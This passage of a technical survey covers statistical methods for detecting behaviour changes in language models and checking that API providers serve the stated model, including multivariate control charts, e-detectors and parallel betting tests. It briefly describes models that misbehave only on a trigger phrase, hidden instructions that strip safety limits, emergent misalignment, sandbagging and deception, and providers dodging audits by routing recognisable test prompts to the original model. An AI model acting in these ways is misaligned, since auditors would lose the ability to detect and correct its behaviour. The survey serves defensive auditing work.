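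Prior knowledge of when changes tend to occur can speed up detection. In *Optimal Parallel Sequential Change Detection under Generalized Performance Measures*, Lu, Chen and Li (2022) assume that the streams are independent and that the user knows how likely a change is at each time. They stop collecting data from a stream once they have flagged it. When the simulated changes followed the assumed probabilities, one version of their method made its first report about 26 observations after the earliest change, compared with 53 for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. But those probabilities implied that half the streams would eventually change, and when none did, this version raised a false alarm in 95 per cent of runs. An auditor rarely has reliable probabilities for when a provider will replace a model.

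Normal data with a known shift are also easier to monitor than behaviour scores. In a further simulation, Dandapanthula and Ramdas used correlated data with many extreme values and bet only on whether each value was positive or negative. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure again identified the changed streams earlier than Bonferroni, and its false discovery rate stayed well below 5 per cent. Unlike φ, the bettors in these simulations did not have to learn their bets from the data.

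### Asking only whether anything has changed

An auditor who does not need to know which behaviour has changed can often raise the alarm sooner. Factories have long done this with *multivariate control charts*, which combine several measurements of a product in one statistic. Hotelling's chart calculates, for each batch of n answers,

T² = n (x̄ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x̄ − μ)

where x̄ is the batch's average score vector, μ is the baseline average and Σ is the baseline covariance matrix, which describes how much the scores vary and how they move together. Take two scores with a correlation of 0.8. If one answer is one standard deviation above average on both, T² is about 1.1. If it is one above on one score and one below on the other, T² is 10, because that combination is much rarer.

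Hotelling's chart looks at each batch by itself, so it detects large shifts quickly but is slow to find small, lasting ones. The multivariate CUSUM chart (MCUSUM) adds up the deviations from μ as vectors and pulls the total towards zero in every round. The multivariate exponentially weighted moving average (MEWMA) gives recent answers more weight:

zₜ = r(xₜ − μ) + (1 − r)zₜ₋₁

where r is between 0 and 1. Both charts raise an alarm when the accumulated vector is too long, measured with the help of a covariance matrix.

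The standard thresholds for these charts assume roughly normal data and a good estimate of Σ. Toxicity scores that are nearly always close to 0 are not roughly normal. The charts are also designed to find changes in averages, so they are a poor choice for detecting a new link between refusals and insults that leaves both rates the same.

Other methods calculate a CUSUM for each stream and then combine them. One method raises the alarm when the largest CUSUM passes a threshold. In 2010, Mei proposed adding up the logarithms of the CUSUMs, counting any negative logarithm as zero. Xie and Siegmund's method from 2013 is meant for changes in a small share of the streams. For each stream, it calculates U, the number of standard errors by which the recent average is above normal. It then adds up log(1 − p + p × exp(U²/2)) over all streams, where p is the share of streams expected to change. With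 p = 0.1, a stream one standard error above normal adds only 0.06 to the total, while a stream four above adds 5.7, so the noise of many unchanged streams has little effect.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared these methods on 50 independent normal streams, with thresholds fitted to an ARL of 1,000. The table gives the average delay in runs with no alarm before the change.

| Statistic | 5 streams shift by 0.4 | 25 shift by 0.4 | 5 shift by 0.75 | 25 shift by 0.75 |
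|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest CUSUM | 44.0 | 27.5 | 15.7 | 10.4 |
| Sum of log CUSUMs | 37.2 | 8.0 | 13.3 | 3.0 |
| Xie and Siegmund's mixture | 33.9 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 3.4 |

The sum is best when half the streams change, and the mixture is best when a tenth do. With 25 shifts of 0.4, however, the mixture raised an alarm before the change in about 9 per cent of runs, compared with 3 to 4 per cent for the other two methods.

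The largest CUSUM is never the fastest method in this table, but the simulations did not include a change in a single stream. By a rough calculation for shifts of 0.4, the sum averages about 39 when nothing has changed, and its fitted threshold was 58. One changed stream adds 0.08 per observation, so it would need about 235 observations to raise the sum to the threshold by itself. The logarithm of the largest CUSUM had a threshold of 7.8, which one stream would reach after about 97 observations. Chance movements in the other 49 streams would often push the sum over its threshold before 235 observations, but the largest CUSUM should still be faster. It therefore suits an auditor who expects a large change in one behaviour, while the sum suits one who expects small changes in many.

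Adding the logarithms multiplies the evidence, which is safe for independent streams but not for streams of scores given to the same answers. The auditor would have to fit the threshold to streams with the same dependence as her own. Dandapanthula and Ramdas used 800 simulated runs to fit the sum's threshold. With an ARL of 1,000, that is roughly 800,000 rounds, so she would probably have to resample stored answers.

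E-detectors offer two ways round this problem. The auditor can raise the alarm when the average of the d e-detectors reaches 1/α, which guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α under any dependence that leaves each of them valid. But the largest e-detector usually dominates the average, so small changes in many behaviours add little to it. To detect those, she can use a spread bet, which divides each stake among the behaviours, and put its factor into the Shiryaev–Roberts formula. If the rates of two independent behaviours both rise from 30 to 40 per cent, with a tolerance of 0.02 and an ARL of 10,000, the ideal spread bet needs about 740 pairs, while separate e-detectors with a Bonferroni correction need about 1,590. Nobody seems to have tried the spread bet with the Shiryaev–Roberts formula in simulations.

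### What it costs to name the changed behaviours

In the simulation with 25 shifts of 0.4, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-detectors took 27 observations to identify its first changed streams, while the sum detected that something had changed after only 8. With five changed streams, the figures were 44 and 37, so identifying streams took 7 extra observations rather than 19.

The extra delay comes partly from the task itself. Suppose refusals, insults and toxicity have all changed. The insult and toxicity scores don't show whether refusals changed, at least when the streams are independent, so the auditor needs enough evidence from the refusal scores alone to name refusals. For independent normal streams with a shift of μ, Dandapanthula and Ramdas use this argument to prove that no procedure with an error over patience of at most α can have a worst-case delay much below 2 log(1/α)/μ²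 when α is small. Both of their procedures reach this limit as α approaches zero.

She can run both kinds of test, treating a joint alarm as a reason to look more closely and using the separate e-detectors to decide what to report. If an alarm from either kind counts as a finding, the two should share the error budget.

### Adding and retiring behaviour scores

Over a long period, the auditor will probably want to change the list of behaviours, for example by adding a score for a newly discovered kind of harm or retiring an outdated classifier. Lee, Chen and Li (2025), in *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, study the same problem for sensors that join and leave a network.

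The procedure keeps a Shiryaev–Roberts statistic for each sensor and updates it only when the sensor is active. At time t it divides every statistic by t and applies e-BH with K, the largest number of sensors that can be active at once. Each update adds one new bettor with one unit, so however often sensors come and go, the bettors have brought in at most K × t units after t rounds. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α at every fixed time. The choice of active sensors may depend on past data but not on future data, so an auditor would have to choose which scores to use before seeing the next answers.

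A new score starts from zero but has the same threshold as the old ones. With at most 12 scores and α = 0.05, the score for a behaviour added at round 5,000 must reach 1.2 million for that behaviour to be flagged alone. Since the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold, detecting the rise in refusals from 30 to 50 per cent would still take only about 440 pairs.

Lee and colleagues simulated a network of 100 active sensors over 30 rounds and replaced each sensor they flagged. At α = 0.05, 24 per cent of the sensors their basic method left unflagged had changed, compared with 36 and 54 per cent for two existing methods. The basic method's false discovery rate never exceeded 0.5 per cent. A more powerful version reduced the 24 per cent to 15, with a false discovery rate close to the 5 per cent limit, but it requires stronger assumptions about how the sensors depend on each other.

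Lee and colleagues assume that the user knows the distributions before and after the change, but an auditor of a language model does not know them. The proof for their basic method requires only factors whose expected value is at most 1 before the change, so betting factors should also work. The more powerful versions require the full distribution of the statistic when nothing has changed.

The guarantee also applies only at times fixed in advance, such as the end of each month. In simulations by Dandapanthula and Ramdas with 100 unchanged streams, the basic method's error rate was 0.15 per cent at observation 400, but 5.9 per cent when the user stopped at the first alarm. An auditor who wants to act on the first alarm should therefore use a limit on error over patience, which also applies at that time.

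## What has been tried on language models

Richter and colleagues describe the test for several behaviours in an appendix, but they did not run it. Their experiments use one score at a time. Nobody else seems to have published a joint betting test on behaviour scores from two language models either. The closest later work runs many single-score tests in parallel with a Bonferroni correction.

### One score at a time

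The main baseline models were Llama 3, Gemma 1.1 and Mistral, small open models that were current in early 2024. Richter and colleagues corrupted each one by fine-tuning it on 50,000 instructions paired with unsafe answers. They saved ten copies of each model, called checkpoints, at successive stages of the training.

| Comparison | Score | Tolerance | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each baseline with its ten corrupted checkpoints | Toxicity | 0 | 48 per checkpoint, up to 2,000 prompts | Alarm in almost 80% of runs even for the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the baseline |
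| Each baseline with itself | Toxicity | 0 | 24 per model, up to 4,000 prompts | False alarms in fewer than 5% of runs |
| Llama 3 (8B) with five versions trained on unrelated tasks | Toxicity | 0.0038 to 0.076 | 24 per version and tolerance, up to 4,000 prompts | Alarm in every run at the lowest tolerances, fewer as the tolerance rises |
| Llama 3 (8B) with Aya-23-8B | Translation | 0.0072 | 32 | Alarm in nearly all runs after 100 prompts |
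| Llama 3 (70B) with Aya-23-35B | Translation | 0.0604 | 10, up to 600 prompts | No alarm |

The more a checkpoint differed from its baseline, the fewer prompts the test needed. For the closest Llama 3 checkpoints, about one run in five ended without an alarm, so an auditor with 2,000 prompts and one attempt could miss a change of that size.

For the third comparison, Richter and colleagues trained each version of Llama 3 on three randomly chosen kinds of task. The most toxic version was trained to describe code in words, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. To their surprise, it was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. A developer who tested only the version they expected to be risky would probably have missed the most toxic one.

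The first translation comparison gave a a quick result, with an average BLEU score of 0.297 for Aya and 0.168 for Llama 3. Part of this difference may reflect how well the models follow instructions rather than how well they translate. Llama 3 sometimes misunderstood the instruction or added unrequested English text, which can lower the score of a good translation. A second score for whether an answer contains only the translation could have separated instruction following from translation quality.

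For the larger models, Richter and colleagues suggest that worked examples may help a large model more, which would have made the tolerance generous, or that Aya's smaller size may have cancelled out its multilingual training. Ten runs without an alarm are also weak evidence that the test would almost never raise one. A test that raised an alarm in 26 per cent of runs would still go ten runs without one about 5 per cent of the time.

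### What 24 runs can show

The earlier comparison with a repeated Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is based on very few false alarms, one against two for Llama 3. One false alarm in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate from 0.1 to 21 per cent, and two are compatible with a rate from 1 to 27 per cent. By a standard calculation, it would take more than 400 independent runs of each test to distinguish true rates of 5 and 10 per cent reliably.

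The size of RealToxicityPrompts probably limited the number of runs. The dataset contains about 100,000 prompts, and both 24 runs of 4,000 prompts and 48 runs of 2,000 use 96,000.

A less prominent experiment provides better evidence that false alarms are rare. Richter and colleagues compared each of the ten corrupted Llama 3 checkpoints with itself, using different random seeds, in 24 runs per checkpoint. The test raised two false alarms in 240 runs, both for the same checkpoint (8 per cent of its runs). If the checkpoints have similar true false-alarm rates, those rates are probably below 3 per cent.

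With a tolerance, one of the five versions of Llama 3 set off three apparent false alarms in 24 runs at two of the settings. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6 per cent, but that is the probability of exactly three false alarms when the true rate is 5 per cent. The probability of three or more is 11.6 per cent. Some of these alarms may also have been correct. Richter and colleagues counted an alarm as false if the tolerance was above the estimated distance between the models, but their estimates may have been too low, because their estimator tends to give the growth rate of the bettor's wealth, which is lower than the distance.

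### Many scores in parallel

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the closest match to the parallel design, monitors a product built on a language model. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 1 on several criteria. Li runs one bet for each combination of criterion and topic, against the hypothesis that the average score is no more than 0.05 below its usual level. The alarm comes when any bet's wealth reaches RK/α, the Bonferroni threshold for R criteria and K topics.

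One monitor has a cheap judge mark every answer and an expensive judge mark a sample, and uses the sample to correct the cheap judge's marks. In a partly simulated experiment, quality fell in only one topic, on a criterion where the cheap judge missed the problem. The monitor detected the fall for 21 to 43 per cent of the cost of having the expensive judge mark every answer. It raised no false alarms in any of the 16 settings.

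Li also tried one bet per criterion with all topics pooled. When the fall was milder, this bet never raised an alarm, whether the expensive judge marked 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the answers. This may be partly because of the tolerance. With six equally common topics, a fall of 0.2 in one lowers the overall average by only 0.033, which is within the permitted 0.05. Separate bets need a higher threshold, but reaching it takes relatively few extra answers, whereas pooling can make a change undetectable.

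This monitor compares current answers with a past average, whereas Richter and colleagues send the same prompts to two models. If users start asking harder questions within a topic, the scores can fall even though the model has not changed. The bound on false alarms also depends on a good estimate of the usual level, and the margin of 0.05 is partly meant to absorb errors in that estimate.

The second half of the method checks for changes in the judge. Before monitoring begins, Li sets aside some answers that people have marked, and the current judge marks them repeatedly. Since the answers and the human marks are fixed, only a change in the judge can alter the average gap between the two sets of marks. Two bets per criterion test whether the judge has become more lenient or harsher, again with a Bonferroni correction.

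Li tested this part on real changes. When the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected a changed judge in all 60 runs and never attributed the change to the product. When the judge received stricter instructions, which also distorted the product's scores, the method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. In a second experiment, with summaries of texts, it identified the cause in all 240 runs. The judge is itself a language model and its scores are a kind of behaviour, so this seems to be the nearest thing so far to a corrected parallel betting test on a real change of version. It is still little evidence of how well such a test would work for toxicity, refusals and accuracy.

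*Who Drifted* also contains stronger evidence than the Kolmogorov-Smirnov comparison that repeated looks cause false alarms. According to Li, the usual practice in industry is to test a moving window of recent scores at the 5 per cent level every time a new score arrives. On data with no change, this raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of runs. In the runs with a real change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change.

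An older change detector, with a threshold fitted to unchanged data, stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected a switch to a more lenient judge only 8 per cent of the time. Fitted thresholds may also fail on another model. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes detectors, developed on GPT-4o-mini, for a decline in quality during long conversations. With the same rules, a CUSUM detector caught only 6 of 18 declining conversations within 33 turns on Llama 3 (70B) and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 (12B). A second rule caught 11 on Llama and 16 on Gemma, but it also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of 12 stable conversations. The threshold of a betting test does not have to be fitted to a model, although its betting strategy still has to be learned.

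### Many changes to one prompt

Corrections for multiple testing are just as necessary when one score is used for many comparisons. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test whether changing the prompt alters the meaning of a model's answers. They collect several answers to the original prompt and several to the changed one, then compare how similar in meaning the original answers are to each other with how similar they are to the new answers. They shuffle the two sets of answers many times to estimate how large a difference would arise by chance.

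For testing many changes at once, Rauba and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, with more answers per prompt to make up for the lost power. Their main example asks nine models a medical question in each of eight roles, such as doctor, nurse, comedian or child. The results table marks 18 of the 72 combinations as significant, but without this correction. If no role had any effect, 72 tests at the 5 per cent level would produce 3.6 false alarms on average.

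Correcting for the eight characters within each model lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00625. Seven of the 18 results are then certainly no longer significant and two certainly remain so, but the published significance levels are too coarse to show whether the other nine do. Correcting for all 72 tests would leave at most two. Rauba and colleagues call their paper conceptual and ask for stronger empirical evidence, so the example is best read as a demonstration of the method.

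They also compared other models with GPT-4 and found significantly different answers for only two, SmolLM and Llama 3.1. They note that this result depends on the number of answers they collected. It therefore doesn't show that the remaining models behave like GPT-4.

### Whether a provider serves the stated model

Another group of tests checks whether a model offered through an API (a service that other programs can call) is the one the provider says it is. A provider may quantize the model (store its parameters with less precision) to save money, or add a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies its text as machine-written.

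*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text of the answers without scoring any behaviour. Its statistic counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token (a word or part of a word). The models differ if two answers from the same source match more often than two from different sources. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4 per cent, but it had much less power against the mildest quantization.

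They then tested 31 services from nine providers in the summer of 2024, all offering versions of Llama. They flagged a service only if it differed from both the full-precision model and a common half-precision version. As in Berger's clearance test, this needs no correction because every test must reject. But they tested the smaller models on three sets of prompts, and one failure was enough to flag a service, so they applied a Bonferroni correction and ran each of those tests at a level of 0.01/3.

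Eleven of the 31 services differed from the published models. The Wikipedia prompts alone would have flagged eight, and the programming and instruction prompts added three more. The separate results at the uncorrected level of 0.01 also give 11, so the correction doesn't seem to have removed any detections.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the same test to three resellers of well-known models, with eight model configurations and four sets of prompts on mathematics, science and safety. One reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both differed from the official versions on the mathematics and science questions. Testing every configuration on every set would take 32 tests. If all the models were genuine, these would give 1.6 false alarms on average at the paper's significance level of 0.05, without correction for multiple testing.

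In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reduce each answer to a single number, which measures how unlikely its words are according to their own copy of the model. For every prompt, they request one answer from the service, generate 100 from the copy, and find where the service's answer ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so they use a standard test to check whether the ranks from 100 prompts are spread evenly.

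Zhu and colleagues measured performance by sending a varying share of requests to an altered model and averaging the statistical power over all shares from 0 to 1.

| Alteration | Average power |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions that remove safety limits | 0.86–0.90 |
| Parameters stored in 4 bits | 0.39–0.64 |
| Parameters stored in 8 bits (Gemma and Mistral) | about 0.05 |

The last figure is no better than the false-alarm rate. The test also requires a copy of the genuine model, so an outsider cannot use it on a closed model.

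Tests on the text can detect changes in behaviours that nobody has thought to score, but they can flag differences no user would care about. On one service, the word-by-word test flagged Mistral in every run because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged 21 per cent of runs. Gao and colleagues found that distance on their measure was only moderately related to the difference in programming accuracy. An auditor who gets an alarm from such a test would still have to score particular behaviours to learn whether the change matters.

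A tester could use a cheap test of the model's output to decide when to run the behaviour tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests a single token at a time and records the probabilities the service reports for it. It checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published parameters, which users might expect to stay the same.

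### Do behaviours change together?

Several of these experiments show that training on one task affects answers to another. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on a thousand programming examples and tested it by having it continue Wikipedia articles. After one pass through the examples (42 training steps), they detected the change more than half the time. Zhu and colleagues used 500 examples of ordinary instructions or harmful questions and also detected a change within the first pass. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which Richter and colleagues cite, reports that narrow fine-tuning can make a model broadly misaligned.

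If several behaviours usually shift together, an auditor can use fewer prompts by averaging the wealths or spreading her stake across the behaviours. But none of the text tests measures how far individual behaviours moved, so a detectable change in how a model continues Wikipedia articles could be a change in style alone.

There is also some evidence that new versions change some behaviours more than others. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual check of several versions of Claude on programming tasks. Database queries and login functions stayed stable, but tasks that required a particular data format often went wrong in newer versions. One model failed a security test that it had passed the day before, which the paper interprets as a sign of a silent change by the provider. The failure could also have come from randomness in the model's answers, and repeating the test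 would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

Anyone with the stored answers from a toxicity experiment could score them again for refusals, insults and other behaviours without querying the models. They could then run a joint bet, separate bets with a Bonferroni correction and an average of wealths on the same answers, and compare how many prompts each needs. This would also show how much more data it takes to train φ on a longer vector.

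### Rare triggers and selective providers

Adding scores doesn't help if the prompts never provoke the new behaviour. Suppose the current model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and one in 10,000 of the auditor's prompts contains it. With 2,000 prompts, she has an 18 per cent chance of sending the phrase at least once.

One occurrence would not raise an alarm either. With q = 0.4, the bettor needs at least six such pairs to reach 20, which takes 60,000 prompts on average. With ten behaviours and a Bonferroni threshold of 200, she needs at least ten, which takes 100,000 prompts on average. To find such a trigger, she would have to search for prompts that provoke it, which is a different task from estimating how a model behaves on ordinary prompts.

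Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider could also evade an audit by recognising unusual test prompts and sending them to the original model. They therefore use prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, which look like ordinary traffic. If an auditor used a well-known toxicity collection instead, the provider could recognise the prompts, and scoring more behaviours would not help because the responses would still come from the original model.

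A provider that sends only some requests to the altered model makes the change harder to detect, even if it cannot recognise the audit. Suppose the altered model refuses 40 per cent of requests instead of 30, but receives only a tenth of them. The overall refusal rate is then 31 per cent. If the two models' answers are independent, the ideal exact test needs about 25,000 pairs instead of 270.

### Scores that mislead or do not exist

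A classifier or judge may give different marks to the same answer. This noise can hide a change between models even when the marks are right on average and the data are unlimited, a case in which Richter and colleagues claim it does not affect the result. Suppose a judge gives only 0 or 1, and gives 1 with a probability equal to the answer's true toxicity, so that its marks are right on average. If every answer from the baseline model has a toxicity of 0.5, while half of the current model's answers have 0 and half have 1, both models receive 0 and 1 equally often. No test on these marks can detect the change, however many prompts the auditor sends. She could detect it by averaging several marks from the judge for each answer.

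Richter and colleagues added normally distributed noise at three strengths. Such noise blurs a difference between distributions without erasing it, which may be why the detection rates eventually recovered. A judge that gives coarse or inconsistent scores could impair detection more.

When one judge scores every behaviour, its errors can affect all the scores at once. If the judge prefers long answers and the new model writes longer ones, ten quality scores may rise together although only the length has changed. A Bonferroni correction doesn't help here, because it limits alarms due to chance and this difference in the scores is real. The fixed answers in Li's method wouldn't reveal the problem either, since they show only whether the judge has changed, and none of them comes from the new model. The auditor would need people to mark some of the new model's answers.

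Comparing two models directly makes an update to the judge easier to handle. If the same judge marks both answers to a prompt at the same time, two identical models receive marks with the same distribution both before and after the update, so the exact test keeps its bound on false alarms. The test loses this protection if new marks are compared with baseline marks stored before the update.

Some behaviours have no reliable score. Richter and colleagues mention deception, hallucination (stating false things as fact) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below ability). They suggest that a score correlated with the behaviour may still be useful, but warn that something unrelated could then cause an alarm. The change the auditor is looking for can also remove the correlation. For example, if she counts apologies as a sign of refusal and the new model refuses without apologising, her score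 will fall even if the model refuses more often.
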